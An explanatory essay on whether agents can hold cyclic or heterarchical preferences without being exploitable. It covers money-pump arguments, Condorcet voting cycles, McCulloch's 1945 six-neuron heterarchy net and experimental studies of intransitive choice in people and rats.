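# Can an AI agent hold cyclic or heterarchical preferences without being exploitable?

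## What are cyclic, incomplete and heterarchical preferences?

Decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together, normally assumes that an agent can rank its options from best to worst. Cyclic preferences don't fit any such ranking. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to trade B for A, C for B, or A for C. It has a preference between any two of the options, but none of the three is best. In 1945 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that a small nervous system could hold values that dominate one another in a circle, with none at the top, and he called this arrangement a heterarchy. Later writers often use the word more loosely for any values without a single ranking, including incomplete preferences as well as cyclic ones. Decision theorists have mostly replied to the cyclic case with the money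 pump argument, which says that a trader could lead such an agent round the circle and collect a dollar at every step.

Fairly ordinary reasoning can produce cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic cares about both prestige and pay. An extra $500 is too little to make up for a step down in rank, so the academic prefers A to B and B to C. But the extra $1,000 from choosing C over A is enough to make up for the lower rank, so the academic prefers C to A.

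No set of numbers can represent these preferences. If u(A), u(B) and u(C) stood for how much the agent values each option, with the larger number always going to the preferred one, then:

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A),
so u(A) > u(A), which is false of every number.

### From preferences to a scale of value

The standard definitions start from one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when this relation holds from X to Y but not from Y to X. It is indifferent between them when each is at least as preferred as the other. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if the relation always holds from X to Z when it holds from X to Y and from Y to Z. Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity and requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to the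 option it started from.

Preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. Gustafsson supposes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If only taste matters, the drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. These preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no cycle of strict preferences. Now suppose the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and so prefers the cup with less whenever two cups taste the same. The drinker then prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

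The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function (an assignment of numbers that gives preferred options higher values) can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. These numbers give only the order of the options, and measuring how much better one option is than another requires preferences over gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

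In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which this procedure gives consistent results. Their theorem needs two further axioms. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer a gamble between A and C over B if the chance of C is small enough, and B over the gamble if that chance is large enough. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change the agent's preference between them. An agent whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent is an expected utility maximiser, which means its choices can be described as assigning each outcome a numerical value and maximising the average value, weighted by probability. The converse also holds, so an agent with cyclic preferences cannot be described this way.

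The description concerns only what the agent chooses. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that an agent may act as if it were maximising expected utility without containing a utility function or calculating anything with one. Likewise, the lack of a single scale inside a brain or a machine does not show that its choices are cyclic.

### Cycles, gaps, weights and noise

People describe several quite different agents as having "no single ranking" of their values. Only some of them have cyclic preferences.

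An agent with cyclic preferences has a preference between every pair of options, but those preferences don't form a consistent ranking, often because a different feature decides each comparison. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a buyer compares the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the third with the first on beauty. The philosopher John Broome replies that the value of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer is getting, the description should include that change.

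Some apparent cycles do disappear in this way. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when they could go mountaineering would be cowardly. "Home" and "home, as a coward" are arguably two different options, and preferences over the resulting four options need not be cyclic. Redescription needs a limit, though, because without one it would make any behaviour count as consistent. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, so part of the argument becomes about what it is rational to care about.

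An agent has a preferential gap between two options, such as an apple and an orange, when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The usual test for a gap uses a souring, which is a version of an option that is slightly worse in some respect the agent cares about. Let A be the apple and A− be the apple with a one-dollar charge. An agent that is indifferent between A and the orange should take the orange over A−, whereas an agent with a gap still has no preference between A− and the orange, even though it prefers A to A−. Gustafsson makes this insensitivity to souring part of the definition of a gap, because otherwise a gap would be indistinguishable from indifference in practice.

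Gaps in an agent's preferences are easy to overlook, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. For economists who define preference as a disposition to choose, completeness follows from the definition. Most philosophers instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and an agent can lack such a judgement. Sometimes the agent just hasn't thought enough about the options. In other cases no amount of thought seems to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

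The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey held that incomplete preferences are acceptable if the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other requirements, transitivity in particular. The gap between apple and orange meets this condition. Cyclic preferences do not, because the agent can make them transitive only by giving up a judgement it already holds, not by adding new ones.

Someone with many values can still have an ordinary ranking. A committee choosing a design for a building may care about cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety, give each a weight and add up the scores. The academic with three contracts could do the same by putting a fixed dollar value on each step in rank. If a step above assistant professor is worth $700 a year, A is worth $6,400, B $6,200 and C $6,000. If a step is worth $300, the order reverses, with A at $5,600, B at $5,800 and C at $6,000. No fixed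 value for a step produces a cycle. The academic's preferences formed a cycle because the value of a step wasn't fixed. Two separate differences of $500 counted for less than a single difference of $1,000.

Finally, an agent may have one scale and apply it unreliably. Researchers who infer human preferences from behaviour to train AI systems usually allow for this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choices converge on the option with the highest expected utility. In random utility models, the agent always takes the option that currently scores highest, but the scores vary randomly from one choice to the next.

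Suppose A, B and C have utilities 3, 2 and 1, and β is 1. A Boltzmann agent picks A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. If it makes each of the three choices once, its answers will form a cycle in about one case in eight, even though they all come from a single utility scale. These cycles are equally likely to run in either direction. The agent in the running example cycles in the same direction every time, so distinguishing the two agents requires repeated choices.

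### How three consistent voters make a cycle

The simplest way to get a cyclic preference from transitive ones is to take majority votes between pairs of options. Three committee members can each have a transitive ranking, yet a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published this observation in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it as one of the field's two founding insights.

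| Choice | Member 1 (A, then B, then C) | Member 2 (B, then C, then A) | Member 3 (C, then A, then B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

The committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. Each member's own ranking is consistent, but a different pair of members forms the majority on each vote, so the majority preferences can form a cycle. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proved more generally that majority voting among people with strict transitive rankings can produce any pattern of preferences.

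A single mind could work in the same way. The table also describes one person who judges the options by three criteria, say pay, rank and location, and prefers whichever option wins on more of them. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that we should expect circular preferences from people who judge by numerous criteria, and that utility theory cannot represent such people even approximately. Adding up weighted scores avoids the circle because it includes how much better one option is on each criterion, which counting wins leaves out.

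Condorcet's example also shows why a cycle can be hard to tell from noise. An agent that draws one of the three members' rankings at random before each choice will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This looks like a mild but steady cycle, although every choice follows a transitive ranking. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so no mixture of rankings can push all three rates above two-thirds. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reviewed more than 20 studies of people and animals and, because of difficulties like this, concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking.

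### Irrational, exploitable, exploited

People arguing about cyclic preferences tend to conflate three questions: whether the preferences are irrational, whether an agent that has them is exploitable, and whether anyone would in fact exploit it.

Gustafsson considers preferences rationally defective if there is any possible situation in which they lead an otherwise rational agent to pay knowingly for what it could have kept for free. The likelihood of that situation doesn't matter, because he thinks nobody is rational by luck. He says his argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. Other arguments that cyclic preferences are irrational don't involve trading. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", and held that a relation that failed to be transitive would not be preference at all. If he is right, a cycle is a mistake even in an agent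 that nobody could exploit.

*Context dependent choice nonlinear and nontransitive* (1988) argues that intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in too many settings for a theory of rational choice to exclude them. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, Fishburn (1991) found the field still split over the issue. Many economists treated transitivity as the cornerstone of rational choice and attributed the apparent exceptions to bad experiments or careless choosing.

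An agent is exploitable if some series of offers would lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole series in advance. The definition requires this knowledge because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, whatever their preferences, so deception and hard bargaining do not count. Exploitability also depends on how an agent makes decisions. Two agents with the same cyclic preferences may fare differently if one judges each offer as though it were the last and the other looks ahead.

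Whether anyone would actually exploit such an agent depends on its circumstances. Someone has to know about the cycle, control the offers and find exploitation worth the trouble, and the agent has to keep the same preferences while it loses. Bales distinguishes actual exploitation from exploitability when he examines the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers. One premise of that argument is that agents who violate the axioms are exploitable. Another is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, on the grounds that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and that exploitability interferes with competence. The second premise is a prediction about engineering, so a proof that cyclic preferences are irrational would not establish it.

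## Why did McCulloch think a nervous system could rank values in a circle?

McCulloch wanted to explain purposes by how neurons are connected. In 1943 he and the logician Walter Pitts had described networks of neurons as circuits that carry out logical operations. He took the same approach to values in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945). In experiments on aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes, some subjects had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A under constant conditions. According to the theories of value he knew, all values were amounts of a single quantity, so these results had to be mistakes. McCulloch asked instead what kind of nervous system would produce them.

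### Purposes as closed circuits

A reflex begins with a change in some part of the body. Nerves carry a signal from there to the spinal cord or brain and back, and the response reduces or reverses the change. McCulloch called this kind of closed loop a drome, and he argued that all purposive activity runs in such loops. The governor on a steam engine, an example he used elsewhere, works the same way. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and throttles the steam, which slows the engine back down. In a hungry animal, the loop passes through the outside world, and the activity stops once the animal has eaten. Each loop has a distinct end, which the organism pursues for its own sake.

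Choice arises because some acts are incompatible. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), gave the example of swallowing and inhaling. An organism that did both at once would die, so a connection between the two circuits must let one inhibit the other. In the 1945 paper, a preference is only an inhibitory link of this kind. If an animal does A when it could have done B, A's loop has inhibited B's.

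This account allows no preferential gaps. Whenever two acts compete, one loop dominates the other, so McCulloch's organism has a preference between any two ends even if it has no overall ranking of them.

### Nested loops and a crossing

McCulloch drew a hierarchy of values as a set of nested loops, each dominating all the loops inside it. He could draw any such net on a flat page without any connections crossing. In his sense, a hierarchy has one goal ranked above all the others, one ranked below all the others, and transitive preferences throughout. He took this as equivalent to saying that values are magnitudes of a single kind.

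In a circular ranking, A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If A is the outermost loop and C the innermost, the link from C to A has to cross B. McCulloch called this crossing a diallel. The three inhibitory links form a ring that runs across the loops but does not follow any of them. The simplest surface on which the net can be drawn without a crossing is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

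The whole net needs six neurons, two for each loop. McCulloch wrote that an organism with these six neurons would be "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values". It would also have no *summum bonum*, or highest good, because each of its three ends loses to one of the others.

The topology matters less than the paper's title suggests, because the crossing comes from nesting the loops. Three loops placed at the corners of a triangle can be joined in a ring on a flat page without any crossing. The direction of one link makes the preferences cyclic. McCulloch explained it this way himself in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1956), which he had first presented at a conference in 1952. If A inhibits B and B inhibits C, the result is a hierarchy when A also inhibits C and a heterarchy when C inhibits A.

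At the end of the 1945 paper, McCulloch estimated how many cycles larger nets could hold. He did not explain his figures, but a simple construction gives nearly all of them. In it, n items are ranked from top to bottom, and each dominates everything below it, except that the bottom item dominates the top one. Every cycle then goes from the bottom item up to the top one and back down through at least one of the n − 2 items in between. Each of those items can be included or left out, but they can't all be left out, so there are 2^(n−2) − 1 cycles.

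| Items (n) | Crossings | Cycles, according to McCulloch | 2^(n−2) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

The crossings in the table are the links that skip at least one loop, and there are (n−1)(n−2)/2 of them. McCulloch expressed the number of cycles, D, in terms of the number of crossings, d, which gives:

D = 2^(√(2d + 1/4) − 1/2) − 1

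His figure for four items is wrong, since no pattern of dominance among four items contains more than three cycles. He was also wrong that his other figures are all maximums. Five items in a ring, each dominating the next two, form twelve cycles, not seven. These errors don't affect his argument, because he wanted only to show that the number of cycles is finite even for a human brain, which he thought had about 10 billion neurons.

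### What the net does with two options and with three

McCulloch did not work out how his net would behave over time. The following model is about the simplest one that fits his wiring, though it is not his. Each end has a single unit. A unit fires if its end is available and the unit that dominates it is not firing.

Suppose only A and B are available. C's unit is silent, so nothing inhibits A, and A fires. That silences B, and the net stays in this state. In the same way, it settles on B over C and on C over A. Each pair produces the same result every time, and the three results form a cycle.

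With all three ends available, the net has no stable state. In a stable state A would be on exactly when C was off, B on exactly when A was off, and C on exactly when B was off. If A is on, B must be off, so C must be on, so A must be off. Starting with A off leads to a contradiction in the same way. The activity therefore keeps moving:

| Firing now | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A | C starts, because B is silent |
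| A and C | A stops, because C is firing |
| C | B starts, because A is silent |
| B and C | C stops, because B is firing |
| B | A starts, because C is silent |
| A and B | B stops, because A is firing |

After the last step A is firing alone again. Each end gives way to the one that dominates it, so the activity goes from A to C to B and back to A. An agent with these preferences would make its trades in the same order, giving up A for C, C for B and B for A. (If all three units start silent and switch in perfect lockstep, they flash on and off together, which is no more of a decision.)

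The hierarchical wiring differs only in that A inhibits C instead of C inhibiting A. Nothing inhibits A, so whenever A is available it fires and stops the other two from firing, whatever state the net started in.

A more general result explains the difference. In *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks*, Richard (2009) proved a conjecture of the biologist René Thomas for a broad class of networks whose units switch between discrete levels. Such a network can keep oscillating only if it contains a negative feedback circuit, a loop in which a change comes back reversed. Three inhibitory links in a ring form such a circuit because three reversals have the same effect as one. The hierarchical wiring has no loop among its units, so it must have a stable state.

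The rotation also occurs in models where neurons' activity varies continuously instead of switching on and off. *Sensitivity to control signals in triphasic rhythmic neural systems* (2022) describes such a network, made of three competing units. When all three receive a positive drive, the network always ends up in a repeating cycle, with the units becoming active one after another for equal lengths of time. For a standard family of such networks, *Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) proves that the ring is the only three-neuron arrangement whose activity never settles.

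With more than three ends, a cycle does not always prevent the on-off net from settling. Two units cannot both stay on, because one inhibits the other. One unit can stay on alone only if it inhibits all the rest. So the net has a stable state exactly when some available end dominates each of the others. Suppose A dominates B, C and D, which form a cycle among themselves. The net still settles on A, and the organism still has a highest good, although some of its preferences are cyclic. McCulloch's conclusion that there is no *summum bonum* holds for his three-way ring, but not for every net that contains a ring.

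How much the rotation would disrupt an animal's behavior depends on timing. Each of McCulloch's loops stops firing once the animal achieves that loop's end. If the animal finishes act A before C's unit takes over, A drops out and B suppresses C, so the animal does B next and C last. It completes all three acts, in an order that depends on where it began. If the units switch faster than the animal can act, it starts each act and abandons it for the next. McCulloch's net has no rule for picking one of three available ends, though a designer could add one.

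### Rectangles and rats

The circuit could be built, but McCulloch's evidence that any animal has it was thin. Part of that evidence came from his own work in the 1920s. In *Machines That Think and Want* (1950), he recalled showing people three very similar rectangles, two at a time. They preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. At the time he discarded the data as inconsistent. The 1956 paper adds that the rectangles were divided into two, three and five equal parts.

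McCulloch said that the cycle appeared both on average and in individual subjects. The individual cycles matter more because, as in Condorcet's committee, a group average can be cyclic even when every member has a transitive ranking. But in these papers he didn't report how many subjects or trials there were, so a reader cannot check whether the individual cycles were more than noise.

The other part concerned rats. McCulloch said in 1956 that work in animal psychology had shown that if a hundred or so male rats went without food and sex for a set time, every one would choose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food. He cited no experiment. If nearly every rat had chosen this way in all three tests, the result would have been decisive, because rats with transitive rankings could not have produced it, even if their rankings differed.

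McCulloch and Pitts gave a fuller account in 1948, though they also cited no source. They considered rats so deprived of both food and sex that half choose one and half the other. If values had a common measure, these rats should accept equal punishment to get either. But McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the rats accept far more for sex than for food. If the rats are made slightly hungrier, so that almost all choose food over sex, the cycle appears.

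Even if the observations were correct, they would not amount to cyclic preferences in the decision theorist's sense. Suppose a rat will cross a shock of up to 20 units to reach a female but only 10 units to reach food, and yet picks food when neither carries a shock. At 15 units it prefers sex to avoiding the shock and avoiding the shock to food. But the food it turns down comes with a shock, and the food it picked over the female did not. One transitive ranking of complete outcomes covers all three choices:

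1. food without a shock
2. sex without a shock
3. sex with a shock
4. neither food nor sex, and no shock
5. food with a shock

Giving food, sex and safety a fixed value each and adding them up can't explain the rat's choices. McCulloch was right that such a rat has no common measure for its separate drives, but it could still have a single ranking of what happens to it. The circular preferences among rectangles are harder to explain away this way, because each rectangle is the same object in both of its comparisons.

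One experiment also casts doubt on whether hunger so readily makes rats put food first. In *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, Sachs and Marsan (1972) gave male rats food and a receptive female at the same time. Of the 24 rats that had gone without food for one to six days, only five ate before copulating, and only briefly. Two others ate and did not copulate at all. Sachs and Marsan described the two drives as a hierarchy in which sex normally comes first. This conflicts with the first of McCulloch's three preferences, food over sex, but they did not test his cycle, since their experiment involved no shocks and their rats had mated a week earlier.

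### How much six neurons can prove

McCulloch's six-neuron circuit shows that cyclic choice is physically possible and need not come from noise. Unlike a random utility model, the circuit has no randomness, and its choices cycle in the same direction every time. McCulloch said that circular preferences demonstrate "consistency of a higher order", meaning that the organism makes the same choice whenever it faces the same options and that its wiring explains its choices. Decision theorists call such preferences inconsistent because no ranking fits them, which is also true of the circuit.

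McCulloch's argument does not support his conclusion that for values "there can be no common scale". One organism with cyclic preferences is enough to refute the theory that values always lie on a common scale, but it does not show that they never do. In his own hierarchical net, they do.

He also offered no argument that cyclic preferences benefit an organism. The 1956 paper covers machines as well as animals, and in it McCulloch remarked that there is no reason to expect either wiring to have greater survival value than the other. He was admitting ignorance about both, and he did not compare how they would fare. He overlooked two obvious differences: an organism with the cyclic net can waver among three options, and it might pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. His organism makes separate choices between pairs of acts, and he never asked what would happen if it kept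 what it had chosen and someone then offered to exchange it.

### From circular values to missing bosses

The dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" is rule by an alien. Arbib explains in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that cyberneticians came to use the word for any structure that could be mistaken for a hierarchy. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, for instance, used it in 1972 for control structures in problem-solving programs. The sociologist David Stark later applied it to organisations in which several standards of worth compete and none overrides the others. Having several standards doesn't by itself produce a cycle, since people may weigh them against each other or leave some comparisons unsettled.

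von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003), in *Heterarchy*, objected to these looser uses and went back to the 1945 paper, but they read "diallel" as a logical circle. They concluded that nobody could observe a heterarchical process in physics or describe one with differential equations. McCulloch's text doesn't support this reading. He glossed diallels as "crossovers" between nerve paths, and the continuous three-unit network that rotates is itself a set of differential equations.

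Neuroscientists now mostly use "heterarchy" to mean control without a single controller at the top. *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a Cambridge University Press book, credits McCulloch with the term and argues that the nervous system as a whole is heterarchical in this later sense, with many fairly independent controllers. It suggests that they might reach joint decisions by something like voting, with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, determining the winner. If three voters are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

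That arithmetic applies to questions with a correct answer. When the controllers favour different things, their majority preferences can be cyclic, like those of Condorcet's committee. McCulloch knew this could happen in voting. In 1956 he gave the example of three people who each prefer themselves to the neighbour on their right, and that neighbour to the one on their left. He did not apply the idea to a single brain, but a brain that decided by majority could have cyclic preferences even if its ends did not inhibit one another in a ring.

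## Do people and animals really have cyclic preferences?

McCulloch reported cyclic choices in people and rats but did not give the number of subjects or trials. Cyclic preferences are hard to establish because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose someone picks A over B in 70 percent of trials, B over C in 70 percent, and C over A in 60 percent. This person may have a stable cycle and sometimes make mistakes, or may switch between several rankings. They may also have a single ranking but find A and C hard to tell apart, and have picked C more often by chance.

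### Three tests for unsteady choices

Researchers have turned transitivity into conditions on choice rates. Write P(A,B) for the probability that someone picks A when offered A and B.

Under weak stochastic transitivity, the option someone picks more often counts as the one she prefers, and these preferences must be transitive. If she picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then she must also pick A over C at least half the time.

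Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C). *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if choice rates depend only on how far apart two options lie on a single scale, then A and C, the two ends, must be at least as easy to tell apart as either pair of neighbours.

The random utility test, also called the mixture test, lets a person switch rankings between one choice and the next. As with Condorcet's committee, a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. It must also agree with at least one, so any mixture of rankings satisfies:

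1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

For up to five options, checking this "triangle inequality" on every set of three is the whole test. Larger sets need further conditions.

The tests can disagree:

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Strong | Weak | Mixture (sum) | A process that gives these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 12% | passes | passes | passes (1.58) | One scale of value, applied with noise |
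| 60% | 60% | 60% | fails | fails | passes (1.80) | Several rankings, drawn at random |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | fails | passes | fails (2.10) | One ranking, with more slips on the last question |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | passes | passes | passes (1.67) | A cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third, a ranking a third |

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use the rates of 60, 60 and 60 percent to show that someone can pass the mixture test and fail the weak one. The last two rows, from Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), are more troubling. A person with a single ranking fails the mixture test if she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time on two of the questions and 30 percent on the third, while a person whose preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time passes all three tests. So the tests can't show for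 certain whether someone has cyclic preferences.

Most experiments complicate the evidence by making people pick one option or the other. Someone who is indifferent, or who has a preferential gap, may then choose more or less at random. If someone chooses at random between each pair of three options, their choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Poddiakov's *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?* lists the five gambles Tversky used, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e offered an 11/24 chance of $4. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e.

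Someone who ignores a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning will go by the prize, and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances of winning in a and e differ by 4/24, which is harder to ignore, so she may well choose e over a. The academic with three job offers also ignored small differences that mattered once they added up.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in a cycle. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. For each pair, he assumed that a person preferred the gamble they picked more often, and he concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

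In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct distribution, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined the evidence and counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

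They also thought weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong test, since someone who switches between rankings can fail it. In their example, a student repeatedly offers a professor two places to meet, and she always picks the one closer to where she taught that day. Her ranking of the places changes from day to day, and her choices over the term form a majority cycle. When they applied the mixture test to Tversky's eight people, six had choice rates outside the permitted range, but only one was clearly further outside than chance would explain.

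Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They used three types of gamble: an updated version of Tversky's, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. This gave 54 sets of results, one for each student and type of gamble. Two of them failed the mixture test significantly, when two or three would be expected from false alarms alone.

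That is good evidence that cycles on these gambles are rare, but it doesn't show that they are absent. Both failures came from the same student, on the two sets of cash gambles, and both were significant at the 1 percent level, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In simulations, the test detected 77 percent of artificial choosers whose true rates lay outside the permitted range, but it has no power to detect someone who cycles part of the time and whose rates stay inside that range.

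### Asking every question twice

Michael Birnbaum objects that the mixture test's statistics treat each answer as independent of the last. In his experiment, 15 of 22 people gave significantly more similar answers in sessions close together than in sessions further apart. They seemed to keep one set of preferences for a while and then drift to another.

His alternative, the true-and-error model, separates slips from changes of mind by having the experimenter ask each question twice within a short session. The model assumes that preferences stay fixed during the session, so if the two answers differ, one of them was a slip. If a person slips with probability e, her answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A person who contradicts herself 18 percent of the time therefore has a slip rate of 10 percent. The researcher can then count how often a complete pattern of three answers appears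 twice in one session. With a 10 percent slip rate, someone who ranks A over B over C would give the cycle both times in fewer than one session in a hundred, because she would have to make the same slip twice and no others.

The model got its main test on gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three gambles. In one set, the three prizes in each gamble were equally likely:

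- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 whatever happened.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the more likely winner will choose in a cycle.

On this set, 59 percent of the students' answers formed a cycle in the first round and 60 percent in the second. Rates that high are hard to explain by noise. Someone who draws a new ranking before every choice would produce cycles at most a third of the time, counting both directions. Someone with a fixed ranking who follows it at least half the time on each question would produce them at most half the time. But most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction from the one the likelier-winner rule predicts, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Regret theory, which gives disproportionate weight to large differences between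 prizes, predicts this direction.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), Birnbaum applied his model to these results and estimated that 51 percent of the students really had the reverse cycle on that set. The model fit that set, the most striking one, badly, so the estimate may not be reliable. He found convincing cycles in three of the 11 sets, and an average rate of 18 percent for the reverse cycle across all 11. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), Butler took this as general support for the original findings.

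The next experiment gives more reason for doubt. Birnbaum asked 22 American students each question from four of the sets, including that one, 60 times over 30 short sessions. The reverse cycle that 51 percent of the Warwick students seemed to have now had an estimated rate of 2 percent. The students were different, and so was the format, since a single draw now settled both gambles. Whatever caused the drop, the preference depends heavily on the setting.

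Cycles still made up about 14 percent of the estimated preferences across the four sets. Twenty of the 22 students were transitive most of the time, but seven had significant cycles at least some of the time. One followed the likelier-winner cycle in an estimated 95 percent of cases. Another gave mixed answers for 21 sessions, then switched to the same cycle and repeated it without deviation in the last eight. That student's overall choice rates pass the mixture test on all four sets, so a researcher who looked only at those rates would have missed the cycle.

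Eight sessions of identical answers are unlikely to be noise, but they could still be a product of the experiment. The student may have settled on a simple rule to get through hundreds of similar questions. Five other students habitually chose the safer gamble even when the alternative was plainly better. Birnbaum himself suggests that the design could have created some of the preferences it measured.

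### Fast choices and slow ones

Timing people's answers is another way to separate real cycles from noise. People answer more slowly and less consistently when two options are close in value, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include at least one slow choice.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked at two older experiments on gambles and called a choice fast if it took less than that person's median time. The violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices in 54 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in the other.

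Their full test is stricter. It counts A as preferred to B only if, for every possible deadline, the person chose A at least as often as B in the answers given before that deadline. One person in the second experiment chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials. The same person chose the $425 gamble over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent of trials, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 percent. All three preferences pass the deadline test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a real cycle. Another person had rates of 55, 80 and 60 percent in a similar set of comparisons but failed the deadline test on the last one, so the researchers left that case open. The mixture test would have separated these two people in the same way, since the first person's rates add up to 2.15 and the second's to 1.95.

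Like the cycle Tversky was looking for, the cycles they found most often consist of several small steps and one large one, but they run in the opposite direction. People accept a series of small cuts in the prize for small gains in the chance of winning, but when they compare the first gamble with the last, they prefer the first.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such results. Their claim holds as long as the speed of a choice depends only on how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. But people also get faster with practice, so someone who used one ranking early on, while still slow, and another later, when faster, would violate this assumption.

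### What the two sides accept

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Regenwetter and colleagues had doubts about the evidence for cyclic preferences, but granted that a mixture including them might fit the same data. Birnbaum accepts that most people are transitive most of the time, but considers the claim that everyone is always transitive to be refuted. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many individuals in six replications of Tversky's task violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicted. Birnbaum replies that switching between rankings could also produce those violations, and that only an analysis of repeated patterns would settle the question.

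A minority of people probably have cyclic preferences over some gambles, at least for a while. The best evidence is the few people whose choices repeatedly formed the same cycle, not the average rate of cycles in any group. All the evidence comes from options that researchers designed to provoke cycles, usually with small sums at stake.

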